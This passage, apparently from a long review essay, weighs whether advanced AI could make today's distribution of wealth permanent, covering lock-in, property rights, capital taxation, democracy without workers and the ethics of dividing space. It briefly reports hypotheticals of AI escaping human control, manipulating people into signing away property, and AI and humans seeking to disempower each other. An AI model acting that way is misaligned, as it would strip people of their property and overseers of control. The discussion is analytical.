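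The argument rests on large assumptions. The AI systems must reliably share their builders' goals, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. To withstand every human enemy, the institution must also start with uncontested economic and military dominance, for example because most of the world's major powers agreed to set it up. Finnveden and colleagues are confident that the institution could preserve its goals and prevent disruption, but less sure that the AI systems would stay faithful to those goals. They are most confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stopping all progress.

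They claim only that lock-in is possible, but they give one reason to expect some kind of lock-in eventually. If the world has a constant chance each year of entering a state that nobody can leave, it will enter one sooner or later. At 0.1% a year, the chance would be about 63% within a thousand years. But this assumes that such states exist, which is the point in dispute.

### MacAskill's other routes to permanence

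MacAskill thinks some of these methods could work without a single dominant power. Two countries could sign a treaty and build all their military and police AI systems to obey it, if each could inspect the other's systems well enough to confirm that they do. A country could also lock in its own constitution, which would last if the country could keep its share of world power.

A dictator might not need to suppress anyone if his subjects were designed to approve of him sincerely. Most future minds will probably be AI systems, and their designers can choose what these systems want. Parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. People might also alter their own minds, for example to make their faith in a religion or party unshakeable.

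He argues that lock-in could begin long before any of this technology is ready. Leaders who are secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Longer periods in power wouldn't be enough to make leaders' power permanent. Each period would also have to reduce the risk of losing power in the next. Suppose leaders have a 90% chance of keeping power through each period, and each period is twice as long as the one before. Seventeen periods would last more than a million years, but the leaders would have only about a 17% chance of keeping power throughout. If the risk of losing power also halved with each period, their chance of never losing it would be about 81%.

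MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-term future could be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. That estimate is about the value of the future as a whole, not the probability that today's rich will stay rich.

### Drifting goals and rival powers

The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, replies that living forever is not enough to keep anyone's values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, but it consistently stops working well over time. He also doubts that one power would take over the world, because he is sceptical that a single AI system could suddenly get far ahead of the others.

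His examples don't show that an institution couldn't preserve its goals. Firms change partly because their staff leave, whereas an AI institution could reload its original judges. Software stops working mostly because its surroundings change while its code stays the same. But an institution that didn't learn would also stop working as its surroundings changed. If it did learn, its goals might shift, especially if AI systems store their goals the way people seem to, mixed up with everything else they know.

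Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution worried about its values drifting could avoid troubling ideas or halt technological progress. Only a dominant institution could do this, because one with rivals would have to keep learning to keep up with them. The danger of drift is therefore much greater in a world of several powers.

Such a world might never become stable anyway. A reader of MacAskill's summary, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, asks why immortal institutions with conflicting values wouldn't fight and evolve as living things do. Hanson makes a similar point, noting that bacteria compete fiercely even though biologists long thought them immortal. Treaties enforced by AI, or a lasting advantage for defenders, could prevent such competition, but nobody has shown that either is likely.

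Hanson also expects any ruler of Earth to face competition from aliens within roughly a billion years. That is a fair objection to the word "forever", but a distribution of wealth that lasted even a million years would be locked in for most purposes. More important here is his warning that a central power strong enough to prevent a bad lock-in might itself cause one. The same could be true of a world authority strong enough to tax capital everywhere.

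Institutions that people built to last have mostly failed, which is also evidence against permanence. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the causes they list, such as invasion, the deaths of leaders and revolt, need not threaten a dominant institution run by AI systems, so past failures aren't strong evidence that lasting stability is impossible. This is a good reply for those causes, but they don't present their list as complete, and an institution meant to last a million years would also have to survive causes that nobody has thought of.

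### What secure property could do on its own

Christiano's argument concerns wealth more directly, and it doesn't depend on there being a dominant power. He starts from a simple model in which whoever controls resources this year controls what those resources produce next year. If everyone reinvested everything, someone with 1% of the world's resources would keep 1% indefinitely. If some people consumed more than others, their shares would shrink until the most patient owners held nearly everything, and shares would then stay fixed.

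Christiano gives four reasons this model doesn't fit the past. Children don't reliably share their parents' values. Most of the world's income goes to workers as wages rather than to owners of capital. Governments tax or confiscate wealth. And owners die, leaving their money to managers with somewhat different aims.

Christiano thinks machine intelligence could remove all four obstacles. Someone who owned 1% of the machines would also receive 1% of what used to be wages. She could design machines that shared her aims and have one manage her money indefinitely. His answer on taxation is the least convincing. He suggests that AI systems might win political representation, so an owner would have political support in proportion to the share of AI systems that held her values. This assumes that political power would follow wealth, which critics of the lock-in argument dispute. Christiano calls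 his conclusion plausible but very far from certain.

If shares did become fixed, people who expected this would try to build up wealth beforehand. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models this competition. In its baseline scenarios, each household's share after the transition depends on its wealth when the transition arrives, so households compete to save before then. In the model, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. A household that spends everything it earns on food and rent couldn't compete. The permanent distribution would be the one at the end of this competition, which might be more unequal than today's.

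AI systems might themselves become the owners. A reader commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay argues that they will probably end up owning most capital, because rapid change creates new kinds of assets and AI systems will understand these better than people do. Christiano also worries that influence could pass to machines with values very unlike ours. In that case, rich people would lose their position along with everyone else.

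### Wealth, rulers and values

Most of these mechanisms would lock in something other than the distribution of wealth. The table shows what each would lock in if it worked, and what could still change people's shares of wealth.

| Mechanism | Needs one dominant power? | What it would fix | What could still change wealth shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts that bind heirs | No, but needs courts that enforce them | One family's saving habits | New laws, or other families saving more |
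| Owners who never die | No | Who holds each fortune | Taxes, spending and differences in returns |
| No new fortunes from work or business | No | The exclusion of people without capital | Gifts, taxes and differences among owners |
| Armies and police made up of machines | No | Who rules a country | Decisions by the rulers |
| A constitution enforced by AI | Only if it covers the whole world | Whatever the constitution specifies | Anything it leaves open |
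| A lasting advantage for defenders | No | Borders and territory | Trade, and taxes within each country |
| Minds designed to hold certain values | No | What people want | Any transfer those values allow |

The mechanisms that affect wealth most directly require only that property be secure. They would make permanent the division between people who own capital and people who don't, though a government could still end it by giving everyone some capital. Owners' shares of wealth would still change, because patient owners would pull ahead of impatient ones.

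The mechanisms that could stop a government from redistributing wealth keep particular rulers or laws in place, and these might not protect today's rich. A dictator whom nobody could remove could confiscate any fortune. A constitution enforced by AI could protect existing property for a million years, or it could guarantee everyone an equal share of the world's capital for just as long.

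## Whether owners would keep their wealth and whether states would redistribute it

For today's rich to stay rich permanently, their property claims would have to survive the transition, and nobody with power could choose to redistribute their wealth. The first condition makes the second harder to meet, because a share certificate has value only while some authority will enforce it, and an authority that can protect a fortune from everyone else can usually tax it too.

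### Would property claims survive?

In *AI and the Human Condition*, a Stratechery reply to Trammell and Patel, technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it odd to imagine AI that can do everything people do, yet stays under human control and follows the property law of 2025. He thinks such AI is more likely to escape human control. If it didn't, and goods became abundant, he expects people's ideas about property would change considerably.

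These are separate objections, one about machines ignoring the law and the other about people rewriting it. Thompson doesn't explain how people would do this. Abundance alone wouldn't make property pointless, because land and energy would still be limited and their owners would want to keep them. To rewrite the law, someone would have to defeat those owners in politics or by force.

The post *On Owning Galaxies* ridicules the idea of trading OpenAI shares for moons and galaxies. It argues that property rights are entries in government databases and hold only while someone powerful backs them. The Aztecs were very rich but militarily weaker than the Spanish, who took their gold. An AI more powerful than any government could ignore human title deeds in the same way. Even an AI that followed the letter of the law could probably persuade people to sign everything away.

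The post applies the same reasoning to people. The head of an AI company who had made its AI obey him personally would be unlikely to resign just because the board had the legal right to dismiss him. And an AI that acted in everyone's interests would have no obvious reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it arrived.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but he says they leave several premises unstated. He says their argument also assumes that people survive, remain the main owners of capital, and invest sensibly even though AI systems outmatch them, and that property claims hold at any scale.

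He doubts that people would remain the main owners. If the law let AI systems own property, they would be the best investors and would end up with nearly all the capital without stealing anything. For example, if their wealth grew by 50% a year and human wealth by 40%, the ratio of human to AI wealth would halve about every ten years. If the law didn't let them own property, they would find it hard to trade, and the property system might stop working well. Zvi adds that wealthy groups with little power have often lost their wealth to expropriation.

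In a comment on *On Owning Galaxies*, Scott Alexander defends the survival of property as one of several possibilities. He agrees that nobody would keep anything if AI turned against people. But AI companies currently try to make their models follow a written specification, which is roughly to serve users well and obey the law. If this approach keeps working, very capable AI would behave like a good employee, and the new economy would grow out of the old one with money still in use. A company head who wanted the AI to serve him instead would have to get that change past his safety staff, shareholders and the government. Alexander compares this to a hospital boss trying to get his staff to poison the patients he dislikes.

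Other commenters reply that a company acting together might do what its boss couldn't do alone. They also point out that new technology often brings a new elite to power, as when industrialists displaced aristocrats. Alexander answers that anyone who seized control would need allies among today's business and government leaders, who would probably want to keep money.

Even on his account, owners might keep their property only as long as those in power let them. He quotes a scenario he helped write, in which billionaires become trillionaires but still rank below the tiny circle of people who control the AI. A trillionaire could lose everything if that circle changed its mind, so her wealth isn't locked in.

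#### Giving AI systems a stake

One proposal is to give AI systems a reason to protect property by letting them own some. Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that they would then have something to lose from a revolt. Even someone who could easily rob a weaker neighbour has a reason not to, because everyone fears they may be next if expropriation becomes normal. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he says AI systems would come to rely on the property system and wouldn't want to undermine it by killing or robbing people.

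Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to reach a similar proposal. They argue that under present law, people and AI systems would probably face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do better by trying to destroy or permanently disempower the other, whatever the other did, so both would try, even though the conflict would badly harm both. They think such a conflict would be less likely if AI systems could make contracts and own property.

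Assadi's argument is weakest in its assumption that robbing people would make AI systems fear for their own property. *On Owning Galaxies* suggests that they might respect one another's claims and ignore ours. Colonial powers often did this, honouring their own settlers' deeds while taking land from the people who already lived there. Even if Assadi is right, AI-owned fortunes could outgrow human ones. Today's rich might then stay richer than other people while AI systems owned most of the economy.

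Distance would make any claim on a galaxy harder to enforce. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, the news might not reach neighbouring galaxies for millions of years. Zvi also doubts that anyone could collect a tax on a distant galaxy.

### Why existing owners might grow stronger

The opposite worry is that property rights would survive and become more valuable than ever. Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* replies to an essay that makes this case, arguing that AI able to replace workers would give people with capital more power and give states less reason to look after everyone else.

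Today, it is hard to buy results with money alone. A billionaire who wants to build rockets has to find brilliant engineers, recognise their talent, and persuade them to work for her when they may have ambitions of their own. This gives talented people without money a way to rise. Once AI can do the engineering, anyone can run as many copies of the best AI engineer as they can buy chips for. People with money could then buy results directly, and talent would be worth very little to people without it.

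Cheap AI labour would remove one of the main forces behind redistribution by states, according to an argument Alexander summarises. For the past two centuries, a strong country has needed an educated and fairly free population. People whose work mattered to the state could demand the vote, and then a share of the wealth. AI labour would let a country become strong without such a population. Even then, established democracies might keep redistributing for a while.

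Alexander gives eight reasons for doubt, and he thinks government intervention is pretty likely. Governments will have many chances to step in before full automation, and they might well insist that AI systems obey them rather than the companies that built them. Alternatively, AI might be spread among so many companies and institutions that no group could form a coalition strong enough to overthrow the government. Either way, elections would still matter. Voters who oppose wealth taxes today because capitalism drives growth might change their minds once the richest people are immortal and no longer work.

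Taxes could then reduce large fortunes' share of the economy by making them grow more slowly than the economy does. If a fortune grew by 3% a year after tax and the economy by 5%, the fortune's share would halve about every 36 years. Alexander thinks this would eventually make everyone equal, although that also depends on who gets the tax revenue and whether they save any of it.

He is less hopeful that a benevolent AI would level out wealth by itself. Companies and governments each want their AI to obey them, so neither is likely to tell it to follow its own moral judgment.

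Settling space might also give people without capital some bargaining power. The world's roughly 3,000 billionaires could hardly settle the galaxy's about 400 billion stars alone, so they might have to compete for settlers by offering good living conditions. But Alexander admits that they could instead fill their planets with their own descendants or with people they had designed.

His main reply therefore depends on voters keeping control of the state. He doubts that people worried about AI could add much to the existing campaigns for a wealth tax, and thinks they might do more by ensuring that the government is democratic after the transition. For instance, the American government could ask companies to specify that their models should follow the government's instructions over the company's when the two conflict. That would help voters only while they controlled the government, because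 anyone who took power from them would also have the AI.

### Would voters share the wealth?

Trammell and Patel argue that redistribution should become easier under full automation, as long as democracy lasts. High taxes today can discourage people from working hard or starting businesses. When machines do the work, governments no longer need to encourage people's effort by letting them keep much of what they earn. Voters also tend to see income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages, so a government might be able to equalise it without making people fear for their other rights.

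But taxes would still discourage saving, and saving would matter more than it does now. In an economy without workers, growth would come from people investing their income in more machines. Trammell and Patel concede that a capital tax would therefore be much more inefficient than it is today.

Suppose capital returns 50% a year and its owners save 80% of their income. Without a tax, the economy grows by 40% a year and is 29 times as large after ten years. If the state takes a fifth of all capital income and gives it to people who spend everything, growth falls to 32% a year, and the economy is only 16 times as large after ten years. But people without capital then receive a fifth of its income, whereas without the tax they would receive nothing.

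The tax rate needed depends on the tax's purpose. Zvi expects a very small tax to be enough for everyone to live in great comfort. If world output were a hundred times today's, a 1% tax on it would raise as much as the whole world now produces. But such a tax could end poverty without changing who owned the economy.

Trammell and Patel want to keep ownership widely spread, partly because power tends to go with ownership. They accept that in a simple model where capital produces everything, a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving. But capital would still end up completely concentrated, so they prefer to tax it directly, at higher rates for larger fortunes.

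They would tax large inheritances especially heavily. They cite research suggesting that about half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing inheritances should do less to discourage saving than other capital taxes do. Zvi objects that the very rich may no longer die.

#### The California vote

In November 2026, California voters rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion that would have mostly paid for healthcare. According to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, 52% voted against it. Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans the state from introducing new taxes on people's financial assets. Legislators can't override the ban, though voters could repeal it. Opponents of the billionaire tax, with large donations from technology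 billionaires, outspent its supporters by ten to one.

Some billionaires had already left California. A Stanford study cited in CBS News' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire wealth tax* found that departures had put about $540 billion, or 30% of the state's billionaire wealth, potentially out of the tax's reach. The study estimated that the tax might raise only about $30 billion, rather than the $100 billion its supporters expected. The proposal tried to account for departures by taxing anyone who had lived in California at the start of 2026, but California Budget & Policy Center's *Billionaire tax explained* warned that opponents would probably challenge that rule in court.

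The vote is weak evidence about what people would do under full automation. Most Californians still live on wages, and a single state can't stop anyone from moving to another. The same voters extended a tax increase on incomes above $371,000, and voters in Washington and Colorado backed higher taxes on incomes above $1 million. But the billionaires had money for campaigns and could take their wealth elsewhere, and full automation could increase both advantages.

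### Democracy without workers

All of this assumes that voters remain in charge. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores an unlikely but catastrophic outcome in which they don't. He argues that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because they needed skilled, healthy workers and wanted to prevent riots and strikes, which threatened production and their own safety. Even feudal lords needed peasants to grow their food and stewards to run their estates. People who owned enough AI and robots would need nobody else, so they would have no material reason to support schools, pensions or a universal basic income.

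Carvalho thinks the rich could also avoid taxes by producing what they need for themselves. A family with a car factory currently pays tax when it sells cars, hires staff and buys food. If it converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, it would no longer buy or sell anything, so there would be no transactions to tax. A state could still tax the factory and the robots themselves, as Trammell and Patel propose, but only if it were strong enough to collect.

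States might be weak at that point, because as people lost their jobs, income tax revenue would fall and more people would need support. Carvalho expects governments to make a deal with the AI companies to get the money they need, which would give the companies considerable influence over how governments spend it.

von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews research on why democracy spread, and much of it supports the view that rulers shared power when they needed people's cooperation. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when governments needed soldiers and taxes. Industrialists came to depend on educated workers. Armies of machines would remove the need for soldiers, and AI would remove the need for educated workers.

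The ability to move capital abroad may also have helped democracy. Owners who can move their capital have less to fear from voters, so they have less reason to resist giving people the vote. Oil wells can't be moved, which is one explanation for why the Gulf states have stayed authoritarian as they grew rich. If this is right, the mobility that makes owners more willing to accept democracy also limits how much a democracy can take from them.

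The Gulf states also show that rulers who don't depend on their citizens' work may share some wealth with them. Von Knebel suggests that rulers in an automated economy might likewise provide basic services to secure their own position, and that such autocracies could be the most stable. Their citizens might live well but would be unable to vote for more.

However, the conditions that created democracy may not be the ones that keep it going. A democracy that enters the transition already has elections, courts and officials used to obeying them, and owners would have to overcome all of these to end it. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, Boix (2021) thinks that economic growth and governments' ability to respond may soften the effects of AI in advanced democracies. But he is concerned with widening wage gaps and social tension, which are much milder shocks than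 the end of paid work. And in the research von Knebel reviews, only about one in five democracies that begin to turn authoritarian avoid breaking down completely.

Trammell and Patel call it hopeless to try to protect democracy by steering technology so that workers always remain necessary, as some people want to do. They argue that rising wages would keep giving firms a reason to replace workers. They think democracy needs a different source of power.

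### The power to disrupt

Trammell and Patel suggest that people can have power because they can cause destruction, even if production doesn't depend on them. They imagine a disgruntled worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him $100,000 a year. This would be a crime today, but they regard that as a political fact rather than a technological one. They don't want anyone to be able to cripple the world, but they hope that, with some imagination, a society could give people enough power to demand a say in its laws. They compare this to physical fitness, which people once got from work and now have to get from the gym.

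Spreading this kind of power widely would be very dangerous. Suppose a million people could each release a deadly virus, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one would do it that year is about 63%. Von Knebel raises the same problem with cheap autonomous weapons. If enough citizens had them to restrain a government, some of the weapons would probably reach people who wanted to use them for other purposes.

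The threat of a virus might not restrain the government. A reader commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay points out that a virus kills people but doesn't harm data centres. The more a state relied on machines, the less such a threat would worry it. If the threat did work, the state would see a large, free population as a danger and might want to reduce it.

Ordinary weapons have a poor record as well. Von Knebel finds little correlation across countries between how many citizens have guns and how democratic the country is. Libya had about 15 guns for every 100 people in 2007, but rebels still needed NATO air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. Defenders of an armed citizenry reply that people don't have to win, because the losses they inflict may be enough to deter repression. That reply is weaker against a ruler whose soldiers are robots, since he can replace them from a factory.

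Trammell and Patel are right that people who lose their jobs need not lose all their power. But neither they nor their critics describe a power to disrupt that would be strong enough to restrain such a ruler and safe enough to give to everyone. Legal control over what AI systems will do, as Alexander suggests, would be much less dangerous, but it would have to be in place before a ruler could refuse it.

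### Taxing capital that can move

Even a secure democracy would find it hard to tax capital if it acted alone. People care much more about which country they live in than about where their factories are. Governments already tax capital income at lower rates than wages, which Trammell and Patel put down mainly to how easily capital moves.

An investor doesn't have to ship her machines abroad to escape a tax. She can leave them where they are and build all her new ones somewhere else. Suppose she has one unit of capital in each of two countries when one of them raises its tax. If she invests all her returns in the other country, her capital there after *t* years is

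$$2(1+r)^t - 1$$

where *r* is the rate of return. This ignores depreciation and the tax itself. At a 5% return, it takes her about eight years to have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one. At 100%, it takes about seven months. Trammell and Patel give rounder figures of about a decade and one year. A government today therefore has years in which to notice that investment is leaving and change its policy, but under full automation it might have only months.

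Depreciation would speed this up. If AI chips lose 30% of their value a year, an investor who stopped replacing them would have about half as much capital left in the high-tax country after two years.

Owners would also have more places to move their capital. Factories that need no workers could even operate in international waters or in space, where no country has the right to tax them. Governments can tax land and minerals without driving them abroad, but as long as these earn only about 5% of all income, a tax on them can't raise more than that share.

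Companies can also move their profits without moving their factories. Carvalho describes how an AI company could register its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its subsidiaries elsewhere for using it. Most of the profit would then appear in the haven. Other countries might keep cutting their own taxes to compete with one another.

Governments have sometimes forced tax havens to cooperate. In 2010, the United States threatened a 30% tax on payments to foreign banks that failed to report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. Such threats work because tax havens have small populations, which limit the size of their economies. If machines could produce without workers, a tax haven that attracted enough capital could outgrow the countries trying to punish it, and might threaten them militarily.

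Zvi is less worried about this. He thinks the major powers could tax capital worldwide if they wanted to, by restricting its movement and imposing their will on weaker countries. American limits on chip exports show that governments do try to control where valuable machines go, although the leaks and reversals so far are not encouraging. Trammell and Patel have some hope, which they call tenuous, that AI could help countries keep to an agreement by catching cheats quickly and making threats of punishment more believable. If the major powers no longer answered to voters, they might not want to tax capital at all.

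### Sharing that stops at the border

Suppose a rich democracy solved all these problems and divided the income from its machines equally among its citizens. Inequality within the country would disappear, but people in poor countries would gain nothing, because they couldn't vote there. If the rich country's average income was five times a poor country's before the reform, it would still be five times as high afterwards. Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues estimate that perfect equality within every country would still leave roughly half of today's global inequality.

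Poor countries couldn't easily get a share by taxing foreign owners, either, because the owners could move their profits or build elsewhere. Carvalho expects developing countries to have very little bargaining power in such a world, except for those that control critical resources such as rare minerals. The others would depend on what foreign governments, companies and individuals chose to give them.

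Trammell and Patel think redistribution between countries would become even more valuable, but they consider it even more utopian than a global tax on capital. Rich countries can already afford to share much more than they do. In 2024, donor countries gave only about a third of 1% of their national income as official aid.

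## Whether lasting inequality is wrong if everyone is rich

Even donating a very small share of their wealth could let the rich end poverty if they became rich enough. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* gives the example of American billionaires spending 1% of their wealth on people abroad. Once that wealth had doubled 16 times, 1% of it could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. This would take 16 years if the wealth doubled every year. At the 18% growth in Coefficient Giving's model, it would take more than sixty years, and many of today's poor would die before then.

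AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and five co-authors published in July 2026, describes a world where everyone becomes rich. They recommend that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI that is smarter than people in every way) until 2040. In the scenario, AI becomes able to do most office jobs in the 2030s, and people receive a citizen's dividend. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives this dividend as $25,000 per person in 2033, rising to $1.6 million in 2035. The average person's real wealth grows about 200-fold, according to a footnote in the scenario.

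If every income in the world rose 200-fold, someone on Burundi's average of €50 a month would have €10,000 a month, a little less than the average in Luxembourg today. The average Luxembourger would have €2.4 million a month. Poverty as people know it would end, but the ratio between the two incomes would not change.

### How *AI 2040* would divide space

The largest inequality in the scenario comes later, in space. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, says the team kept this material out of the main text because it feared that mention of galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington. The material appears instead in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance.

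A LessWrong post, *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, criticises the epilogue's arrangement, in which everyone would receive claims on space and could sell them for assets on Earth, so the people who were rich before AGI would end up controlling most of space. A separate 10% of resources would go to people who had behaved altruistically. The supplement also considers making people wait before they sell, which it describes as somewhat paternalistic, and releasing space slowly, with 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. According to Forethought, it suggests that every probe sent to another star might carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to stop the colony from seizing others' property.

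An equal claim would be about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or roughly two galaxies. One reader commenting on the Alignment Forum post *AI 2040 Plan A* doubts that there is enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell their claims, which seems too optimistic. On today's distribution of wealth, the richest tenth of adults could offer everyone in the poorest half nearly four times what they own by spending only a tenth of their own wealth. If everyone in the poorest half accepted, the richest tenth would hold 60% of space. People with a dividend of $1.6 million a year would find such an offer easier to refuse, but since few have any use for a galaxy, many might still accept.

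The scenario accepts this result because even the poorest would be rich by today's standards, and because the rules would forbid slavery and torture everywhere. It also treats massive redistribution as politically unrealistic, and human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power as the likely alternatives to its plan. One author adds in the comments that the epilogue only illustrates what a solution might look like. The author also says that by then people should mostly leave such questions to AI systems good enough at philosophy to answer them, though building such systems may be very difficult.

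### Would a galaxy each be enough?

Sufficiency is the view that justice requires everyone to have enough. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that if everyone had enough, it would not matter morally that some had more than others. Alexander gives a half-joking version of this argument in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. So even if a few AI bosses ended up owning everything, Alexander writes, his readers would at worst own a habitable moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

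The LessWrong critic replies that the stakes are lifespans. A second mansion adds little to a good life, but a second galaxy contains twice as much usable energy, which could keep someone alive, or keep a computer running her mind, for twice as long. Suppose a person has resources *R*, lives for *T* years, and gets welfare *u*(*c*) from a year in which she uses an amount *c*. Her lifetime welfare is

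$$W = T\,u\!\left(\frac{R}{T}\right)$$

Using twice as much in one year might improve that year only slightly. But she could instead find the yearly amount *c*\* that gives the most welfare per unit of resources, use that much every year, and live for *R*/*c*\* years. Her lifetime welfare is then

$$W = R\,\frac{u(c^*)}{c^*}$$

which is proportional to *R*. Someone with a thousand galaxies gets a thousand times as much out of life as someone with one, despite the diminishing returns within each year. In the critic's words, the poorer person is condemned to die "roughly 1000x sooner" because of who happened to be rich when AGI arrived.

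The critic's argument depends on every extra year of life being worth as much as the last, which the critic finds plausible but doesn't establish. This is hard to judge for such long lives. All the energy the sun will give out in its lifetime, if it could be stored, would run a 100-watt human body for about 4 × 10³⁴ years, and a galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars. Whoever lived through the last of those years would probably not be the same person in any sense that matters to the one who started, so Frankfurt could reasonably say that a person with a galaxy has enough.

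The argument is more troubling for someone who has sold her claim and has to keep paying for whatever keeps her alive. The critic points out that poor people in rich countries rarely starve now, but some still die because they are homeless or can't get medicine that exists. As technology advances, people can die for lack of things that didn't exist before. A sufficientarian who defines "enough" by the standards of 2026 would have to accept deaths in 2100 that a little more money could prevent. If the standard rises with what is possible, even a rich underclass might not have enough.

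### Priority and equality

Derek Parfit distinguished two views that favour giving more to the poor. On the priority view, a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Egalitarians, in his sense, think it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others.

Suppose one person has a thousand galaxies, another has one, and the critic is right that years of life rise in proportion to resources. Moving one galaxy from the first person to the second would double the second's life and shorten the first's by 0.1%. The total number of years would not change, so someone who cared only about total welfare would have no reason to make the transfer. The lifespan argument therefore gives the poor a stronger complaint but removes one of the usual reasons for redistribution, that money does more good for the poor. The priority view still favours the transfer, because the years go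 to the person with fewer.

People who hold this view accept inequality when it leaves the worst off with more than they would otherwise have. A large reward for inventing a medicine might do that. Unequal ownership of galaxies is harder to justify this way, because nobody made them. Settlers may need some reward for developing them, but it needn't include permanent ownership of a thousand galaxies.

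Egalitarians object to the gap even if closing it would benefit nobody. Parfit challenged this with his levelling-down objection. If the richer person's other 999 galaxies were destroyed, the two people would be equal and nobody would be better off, yet an egalitarian has to say that the world would have improved in one respect. Larry Temkin and other egalitarians accept this but reply that fairness is only one of the things that matter, so they needn't favour the destruction overall. The objection has less force here because *AI 2040* has to choose how to divide resources that nobody owns yet, and dividing them equally would not require destroying anything.

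A harder question for egalitarians is whether voluntary sales make the resulting inequality fair. Many of them object only to inequality that people didn't choose. If everyone starts with two galaxies and one person sells hers for a house by the sea, she has less of the universe because she preferred the house. But people with very little money choose under more pressure than people with a lot, and nobody knows what a galaxy will be worth in a million years. Her children would also be born into a universe that other people already owned, though they had no say in the sale.

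### Power over other people

Relational egalitarians care about how people stand towards one another. Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1999 that the aim of equality is to end oppression and let people live together as equals, and she criticised philosophers who treat equality mainly as compensation for bad luck. Philip Pettit developed the related idea that one person dominates another if he can interfere in her life at will, even if he never does, so a slave with a kind master is still dominated.

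On this view, Alexander's moon owner is badly off. She lives comfortably because Amodei kept a promise, and if he could take the moon back, her comfort would depend on his goodwill. But someone with her own galaxy and a reliable nightwatchman might be safe from a neighbour who is a thousand times richer but lives millions of light-years away and can't employ her, evict her or outbid her for a flat. Their inequality could involve less domination than an ordinary workplace does today.

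The danger would be greater inside each galaxy. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* worries about handing large parts of the universe to religious and other fanatics. Another replies that the rules could ban slavery and torture and give people a right to leave, and that tolerance has worked better than fighting over whose beliefs should win. But everyone born after all the territory had been claimed would be living on somebody else's property, and a right to leave would do little for those who had nowhere to go and couldn't afford the journey.

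Rich owners might also change the rules. A reader of the LessWrong post argues that past a certain point inequality reinforces itself, because the rich use what they have to take more, often legally by paying for favourable laws. People could vote to give Forethought's version of the nightwatchman new instructions, and it might also collect taxes. That would protect the poor if each person had one vote, but would do very little for them if votes were allocated by how many galaxies each person owned. Forethought says it would probably oppose creating a nightwatchman without strong guarantees that it would enforce only a narrow set of rules, since it would have overwhelming power in every star system.

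### Shares with an unjust origin

A different complaint is about where the largest fortunes came from. Suppose a family's money goes back to a sugar plantation worked by slaves. The family invests it in an AI company and later exchanges its shares for a thousand galaxies. It could buy them only because its ancestors stole other people's labour, even though nobody stole the galaxies themselves. If the descendants of the enslaved have one galaxy each, they are rich, but they may still be owed something, because a victim's later wealth doesn't cancel the debt for a theft.

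Even people who don't mind inequality can make this complaint. Robert Nozick, who defended the right to hold very unequal fortunes, argued in 1974 that a holding is just only if people acquired it justly and then passed it on by free exchange or gift. He thought that violations of these conditions should be corrected. If shares of wealth became fixed, the gap in living standards that the *mita* left in Peru could outlast every other trace of Spanish rule, even if everyone on both sides of the old boundary were a millionaire.

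It is hard to say how much anyone is owed. Most of today's wealth is recent, and a fortune that began with conquest may come more from later work and luck than from the conquest. The victims' descendants would also not exist if history had gone differently, so one can't ask how well off they would have been without the crime. A common answer is that the victims themselves were owed compensation and their heirs inherited the claim, as they would inherit a claim to unpaid wages.

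Jeremy Waldron argued in 1992 that changed circumstances can extinguish a claim to redress for past injustice, for example when many other people have come to depend on land that settlers once took. This is a serious argument against returning land when doing so would ruin its present owners. It is much weaker in a world of plenty, because someone with a thousand galaxies could give up half of them without hardship.

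Dividing space might also repeat part of the original wrong. Utrata (2024), in *What's Wrong with Outer Space Colonialism?*, objects to the common claim that colonising space is harmless because space is empty. She argues that people who call space empty are already imagining it as plots of territory that somebody can own, and that this way of thinking helped colonisers take land from indigenous peoples. The comparison raises the question of who gets to decide that space becomes property, though it doesn't show that settlers would be stealing, since space has no inhabitants as far as anyone knows. In November 2026, President Trump proclaimed that American citizens have a right to settle the solar system under American law, according to *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* (2026).

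### Which objections need permanence

On the relational view, domination is wrong however briefly it lasts, though worse if the person dominated can never hope to escape. A historical claim doesn't depend on permanence either. It arises as soon as the theft occurs and, on Waldron's view, may weaken with time. On the priority view, an arrangement is wrong whenever a feasible change would help the worst off enough, and a longer delay adds to what they lose. On the sufficiency view, the wrong lasts as long as someone has too little, so there is nothing wrong with a permanent gap if everyone has enough.

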